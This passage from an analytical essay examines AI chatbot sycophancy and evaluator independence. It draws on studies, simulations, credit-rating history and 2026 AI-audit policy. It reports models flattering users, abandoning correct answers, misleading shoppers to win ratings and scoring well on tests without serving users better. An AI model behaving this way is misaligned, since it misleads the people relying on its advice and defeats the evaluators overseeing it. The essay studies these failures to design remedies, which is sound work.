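The hard puzzles were hard for the models as well as the user, so the rise from facts to hard puzzles supports the prediction less than it appears to. Models gave in 35.5 per cent of the time on hard puzzles they couldn't solve, and only 3.5 per cent of the time on those they could. Two of the models took the test again at their maximum reasoning settings, and neither gave in on any puzzle. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly finds that models give in more often when their original answer was wrong. Most of the puzzle results therefore seem to reflect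 the models' inability to solve the puzzles rather than an effort to please.

Personal choices are better evidence of flattery, although there is no answer key to show how many of those endorsements were mistaken. More reasoning helped less here, cutting Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44 to 25 per cent but leaving GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90. The low rates for contested policies and unknown quantities are evidence against the simplest version of the prediction, since users can't easily check those answers either. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the low rates to training in neutrality and truthfulness, which suggests that developers can restrain flattery even where nobody can verify the answer. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would use questions that the model can answer reliably and vary only how easily the user can check them.

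If developers compete for users' approval, newer models might also flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. This is good evidence against a steady rise in flattery. It fits a market in which developers have already reached roughly the level of flattery that users like, though it doesn't prove that users' approval caused this.

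Rating shopping also suggests that people will regenerate an answer or ask a rival chatbot until they get a favourable verdict. People do consult several models. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), some users said they checked one model's important claims with another. In *LLMartini* (2025), 63 per cent of users thought three to five models were enough for a comparison, though one or two would do for questions with fixed answers. People thus compare the most models where answers vary most, which is also where choosing the best of several produces the largest bias. But these users were looking for errors, more information or a style they liked, and neither study measured whether they discarded unwelcome verdicts.

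Some evidence suggests that people choose advisers who share their views. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8 per cent of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. However, 75.4 per cent of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so political agreement can't have been the only reason. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people sought AI advice more for decisions where it was more likely to reinforce their leanings. People wanted it most for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones.

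Choosing an agreeable adviser is different from collecting several verdicts and hiding the bad ones. A developer could test whether users do the second by comparing the answers they keep with those they regenerate, and checking whether the difference is larger when the answer is meant for a lender or an employer. If users act like issuers, it should be. A second opinion would offer limited protection even to an honest user. If every chatbot leans the same way, their agreement is no more reassuring than two matching AAA ratings on a CDO.

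## Which fixes for evaluator independence carry over to AI

Asking a second chatbot helps little if both tend to give praise, so the more promising remedies change how developers train and test the models. Most of these remedies have a counterpart in finance or in the Gujarat audits. A developer can change its reward formula on its own, but it needs a better measure to reward than users' approval.

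### Graders who did not receive the advice

Auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate once factories no longer chose or paid them. The nearest equivalent in AI training is to have a randomly assigned person other than the user grade the advice. For the café plan, the grade would come from someone with no connection to the owner instead of from the owner's thumbs-up. This grader would read the figures and the reply, and judge whether the reply gave enough weight to the high rent.

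Developers already do something similar when they pay crowd-workers to compare answers, with mixed results. When people made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Anthropic's crowd-workers favoured agreement much less than Chatbot Arena's voters did, but training can exaggerate even a small preference. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, a model flatters 69 per cent of the time if 52 per cent of graders prefer flattery, and 31 per cent of the time if 52 per cent prefer the honest answer. So graders have to prefer honesty on balance, not just like flattery less than users do.

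Independent graders also have to recognise the right answer. Sharma and colleagues found that crowd-workers were less reliable on hard misconceptions, even though they had no reason to want the wrong answer. Experts with time to check would do better but cost more. If an accountant earning $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on each café conversation, grading 10,000 of them costs $200,000. A large developer can afford that, but clicks are free and far more numerous.

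A more serious objection is that an outsider may not know what the user needs. Suppose the café's owner would accept a low income to leave a job that is making them ill. A grader who looks only at profit might mark good advice as flattery. Users are also the best judges of whether a reply was clear or needlessly cold. A sensible compromise would be to ask users whether the chatbot understood their aims and independent graders whether its claims were right. The two scores would still need weights, and giving the users' score too much weight would bring back the original problem.

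Expert graders and AI judges have biases of their own. In Bansal and Maini's simulation, each AI judge gave higher scores than the other judge did to the model trained on its own answers. Neither judge had leaked any test questions, so preferences shared by the judge and the model were enough to cause the bias. People or models that write a chatbot's example answers should therefore not also grade the chatbot.

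Developers could also check the graders by slipping replies with known errors into their routine work, without telling them which replies are tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of blind testing for evaluators, borrowing the technique from forensic science.

With these precautions, independent grading carries over well to AI. Its main weakness is that the developer still hires the graders and writes their instructions. A developer could therefore get lenient grades from honest graders, just as US insurance regulators got a lenient measure of mortgage bonds from assessors who showed no sign of favouritism.

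### Rewarding advice for how it turned out

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately is rating their prediction of how it will turn out, and the chatbot's words shape that prediction. For example, a shopping chatbot can earn a good rating by letting a customer believe that a television has a feature it lacks.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant gives its advice, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer buying the television and finding the feature missing. The rater sees this outcome before giving the score used in training. They tested this on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Training on immediate ratings could make customers more satisfied while serving their needs worse. Assistants trained on hindsight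 ratings served those needs much better, and evaluations with human participants gave similar results.

Their mathematical analysis suggests that the method can work even when the simulated outcomes come from the model's own predictions, because the rater no longer has to rely on the assistant's account of the future. But the researchers knew which televisions had the feature, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a particular café will succeed. If the simulator overestimates how many cafés will do well, hindsight ratings, too, will reward encouragement.

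Real outcomes avoid that problem but are slow and noisy. Suppose 50 per cent of cafés succeed after one kind of advice and 45 per cent after another. A developer would need about 1,560 cafés for each kind of advice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would also have to wait a year or more for the cafés' accounts, while leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite.

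Outcomes can also be missing. If a chatbot talks someone out of opening a café, nobody learns whether the café would have worked. If training penalized the chatbot only when a business failed, it could do best by discouraging everyone. Similarly, when Congress increased rating agencies' legal risk, the agencies gave lower ratings that were no more accurate.

Rewarding answers that a computer can check doesn't seem to stop flattery in other answers. Two of the open models that Yang and colleagues studied ended their training with a stage of this kind. Sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons. The average increase across all six was 2.9 percentage points, mostly because of one large rise.

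Outcome rewards therefore carry over to advice that soon proves right or wrong, such as which television to buy. For advice about a café, they would be more useful as an occasional check on the graders than as the main reward.

### Tests that can stop a release

Back-checks in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of an auditor's actual readings. Before releasing a model, a developer can run a similar check by giving it the same figures for a café twice, once with a neutral question and once with a remark about the owner's lifelong dream. If the verdict improves, the remark has influenced it. Such tests cost little, and if the verdict shifts in 5 per cent of cases, a thousand pairs would measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

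OpenAI has promised tests for sycophancy, but it overruled its own testers' doubts in April 2025, so the power to block a release matters as much as the test. Blocking a release can leave the company with a delayed or less popular product, so the people responsible for growth should not have the final say.

A standard test can miss harm to a small group, such as the 2 per cent of simulated users who received bad advice in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Reviewers would need to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one with such a user. They could find the problem sooner by testing separately with profiles of people who seem lonely, dependent or easily led.

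Rereading real conversations also resembles the Gujarat back-checks more than testing the model does. It would show what advice people with savings at stake get from the chatbot. But it reduces users' privacy, so a developer would need their consent or a reliable way to remove identifying details.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to pass, but it can also make scores a worse guide to how useful a model is. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, one evaluator and 51 groups of customers. In the version where language models made the developers' decisions, switching from public to secret questions narrowed the gap between a model's score and how well it served customers on ten of 13 tests and widened it on the other three. The secret version of a medical test, for example, gave more credit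 for general reasoning and less for medical knowledge. The simulated models were better at reasoning, so their scores rose although they were no more useful to the customers.

The researchers chose how the secret tests differed from the public ones, so the count of three is not evidence about real tests. The general point is still good, because a secret sycophancy test made up mostly of factual errors could pass a model that corrects wrong dates but praises bad business plans.

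Release tests carry over to AI better than any other remedy from finance. A developer can question a model thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas it takes years to find out that a bond's rating was wrong.

### Keeping growth targets away from the model

US rules forbid a rating agency's sales staff from influencing its ratings, though breaches continue. An AI developer could similarly keep clicks, return visits and subscription renewals out of the reward. In Meta's experiment, more helpful answers would have meant about 28 fewer hearts per 100,000 messages. That loss looks small for the gain in helpfulness, although a company competing for users may value hearts more than the experiment suggests.

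Removing growth data from the reward is not enough if the company then uses the same data to choose between finished models. Suppose a team trains ten versions without any growth data and releases the one that users return to most. If return rates and levels of flattery are normally distributed across versions with a correlation of 0.5, the released version will be about 0.77 standard deviations more flattering than the average one. OpenAI chose version HH partly because testers came back to it the next day.

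A developer could still use return visits to find faults, such as slow replies or a confusing menu, but could never use good growth figures to excuse a bad result on accuracy or sycophancy. This rule is easier to enforce than the separation of staff at a rating agency, because an inspector can check a reward formula and the record of a release decision more easily than an analyst's motives. But someone must have the right to inspect them, and developers publish little about either.

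### Second opinions and discarded attempts

S&P's ratings became more responsive to risk when Egan-Jones, then paid by investors, covered the same companies. A chatbot app could create a similar comparison by showing a second model's reply beside the chatbot's. The second model should see the café's figures but not the owner's hopes, and it should not be trained on the owner's approval.

The benefit of a second opinion depends on how often both models make the same mistake. If each flatters 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both will flatter in 36 per cent of cases, and the owner will see at least one honest reply in the other 64 per cent. If the correlation between them is 0.9, both will flatter in about 58 per cent of cases, and the second opinion adds almost nothing. Chatbots may well be closer to the second case, since developers use similar training methods and sometimes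 train on the output of one another's models. A second reply also roughly doubles the computing cost, so it makes most sense for decisions that put a lot of money or a relationship at stake.

Disclosing discarded attempts counters shopping for a favorable evaluation. For public rankings, Singh and colleagues propose that Arena publish the score of every privately tested variant. This would take almost no work, although developers would lose some secrecy about unreleased models.

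This kind of disclosure is harder with individual users. An app could label a report for a lender with the user's instructions and the number of times they had regenerated it. But the user could avoid the label by copying the text or starting again in another app, so the lender would do better to run its own check.

### Rotation and liability

Rotation was meant to stop a rating agency from growing too close to its client. A chatbot can develop a limited form of this closeness by storing information about a user, which can make it more sycophantic. The simplest form of rotation is starting a new conversation with memory switched off, which is free. However, the user must then explain the situation again, and the chatbot may miss something relevant that it would have remembered.

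Developers can also rotate the people who grade answers and write tests, so that a model doesn't learn the tastes of one small group. Switching to a rival company's chatbot helps less if training on similar data has taught that chatbot to flatter too.

Liability would make the developer pay for harm that its chatbot's advice causes. Yang and colleagues note that cases involving reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide have already led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The threat of such lawsuits gives a developer a strong reason to prevent the worst failures. Liability is less useful against everyday flattery, because the owner of a failed café would struggle to prove that the chatbot's advice was wrong or that they would have kept their savings without it.

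The American experience with rating agencies also suggests that a developer might respond to liability with vaguer answers and more warnings instead of better advice. Telling the owner to "consult a professional" protects the company, but the owner doesn't learn that the rent is too high. Liability carries over best for severe harm that the developer could have found by testing.

Some new measures could reduce legal liability. Kalkar and colleagues report that a Connecticut law lets a company use an approved assessor's verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. A draft federal bill would shield the assessors themselves from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The Connecticut law is reasonable if the assessment is rigorous. Otherwise, a company could buy a lenient assessment partly for its value in court, just as issuers bought high ratings for their value under banking rules.

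### Claims the user can check

Regulators tried to make inflated ratings less valuable by removing references to ratings from their rules. The equivalent for a chatbot is to stop asking it for a verdict. The owner can ask what would have to be true for the café to break even, instead of whether it is a good investment. If fixed costs are $12,000 a month and the average customer brings in $4 after ingredients, the café needs 3,000 customers a month, or about 100 a day. The owner can then count the customers at a similar café to see whether that is realistic.

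An answer like this leaves less room for flattery, because the owner can check each number separately. The chatbot might still choose optimistic numbers, but a wrong estimate of the rent is easier to spot than unjustified enthusiasm. Developers could train models to answer this way when a decision is expensive and hard to reverse. But this takes more work, and people often turn to a chatbot to avoid that work.

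Institutions can follow the same principle. A bank could accept a chatbot's report as a summary of the figures without letting its conclusion affect the loan decision. The change is easy to make now, while few rules depend on such conclusions.

### Who assesses the AI companies

The developer has to carry out all these remedies, so outsiders need some way to check that it has. In that check, the developer is the party being assessed, and the public relies on the assessor's judgement.

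Kalkar and colleagues compare current AI assessments to issuer-paid ratings. AI companies generally decide whether to have an outside assessment, who does it and what it covers, and they often pay for it. Developers have reportedly limited assessors' access to model details and given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture. Better access should make the assessments more informed, but it leaves the assessor just as dependent on the company, and disputes have already arisen over what evaluators may publish.

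Lawmakers have begun to set rules for the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe several.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an assessment? | Who may assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Organisations can earn a state designation by showing expertise and independence |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | Up to five organisations that the state approves for a pilot |
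| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers of the most advanced models | Competent auditors who are "financially independent" of the developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for similar developers | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department |

Licensing can keep out incompetent assessors, but it would not have stopped rating shopping, since the agencies that banks chose between before 2008 all had official recognition. Kalkar and colleagues describe no measure that assigns an assessor to a developer. They propose a scheme that would:

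1. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with fees that depend on the company and the complexity of the work.
2. An oversight body would decide which assessors are qualified for which kinds of work.
3. A separately governed administrator would invite qualified assessors to submit test plans, reject inadequate ones and then compare costs. Where several qualified, it would choose by rotation or competition.
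4. The company could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.
5. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings.
6. The oversight body would recheck a selection of assessments, some of them random, and poor work would cost an assessor future assignments.

Assessors could not sell advice on fixing problems to the companies they assess. They could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would not pass by withholding information.

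This proposal is close to the package that worked in Gujarat, and it changes who chooses the assessor as well as who pays. Private letter ratings are a warning against changing only who pays. AI assessors would also be easier to back-check than rating agencies, because a developer can store the exact version of a model and let a second team repeat the tests. The proposal has no equivalent of Gujarat's bonus for accuracy. It relies on the prospect of future assignments, which may have been enough to motivate the auditors there in the first year.

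Most of the bodies the scheme needs do not exist or have no authority to do this work. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share friends, former colleagues and opinions with the staff of AI companies. Random assignment doesn't help much if every candidate has the same blind spots. The oversight body could also have its own interests, like the insurance regulators who were responsible for the companies their formula favoured. The people who wrote the proposal work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, and these organisations might benefit from guaranteed funding.

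A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, through a trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss a critic. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust, and an AI company that funded its assessors this way could let the money run out if it disliked their findings.

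### A simulation of a captured evaluator

Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to study what happens when an evaluator earns money from the developers it ranks. Developers could buy extra attempts at a test and publish their best score. Those that paid also got early information about how new tests would award credit, and some developers had a parent company to cover part of the bill.

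The researchers compared this market with an ordinary one. In 30 pairs of runs that used fixed rules for every decision, concentration was 0.041 higher in this market, on a scale from near zero (many tiny companies) to one (a monopoly). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. In two pairs where language models made the main decisions, concentration was lower in this market, by 0.019 and 0.039.

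In both of those pairs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened, by 0.011 and 0.008, as one would expect when developers publish only their best attempts. But if the gap were equally likely to widen or narrow in each pair, it would widen in both a quarter of the time. The simulation therefore provides almost no evidence about the size of the problem, and none about whether a captured evaluator helps large companies or small ones. Dave and colleagues call the result suggestive at most.

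The simulation also leaves out catering, in which an evaluator relaxes its own standard to keep a customer, the behaviour that did most damage in finance. The simulated evaluator sells extra attempts and early information, so the simulation models shopping with privileged access. To model catering, it would have to let the evaluator decide how strict to be.

### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose xAI business develops its models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control: a company's safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the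 board that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December for each to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As of 6 December there were no known rules on how the companies must choose these auditors or who must pay them. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own. If so, the arrangement is issuer-pays, with the board committee as the main safeguard. Having the auditor report to an independent committee is better than having it report to the managers whose work it checks, but the committee's members still owe their duty to the company.

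The timetable may also require an auditor to start work before it knows what the company will count as a pass. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, a month after they hire the auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The small number of clients makes independence harder. An audit firm that worked only for the six signatories, at equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each. The SEC normally bars a rating agency from rating a client that provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue. Large firms with plenty of other business would depend less on any one AI company, though they might hope to sell it other services.

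Some auditors themselves want stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord's provision for independent assessments, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work in the business, and Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so they may gain from rules that favour established auditors. Still, the argument about undercutting fits the evidence from Gujarat, where the going rate was too low to pay for a full set of measurements. From outside the industry, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

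Even a fully independent auditor might never check for flattery. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and lists risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. Alignment could include sycophancy, but the published commitments don't require an auditor to check whether a chatbot is truthful when people ask about their own plans.
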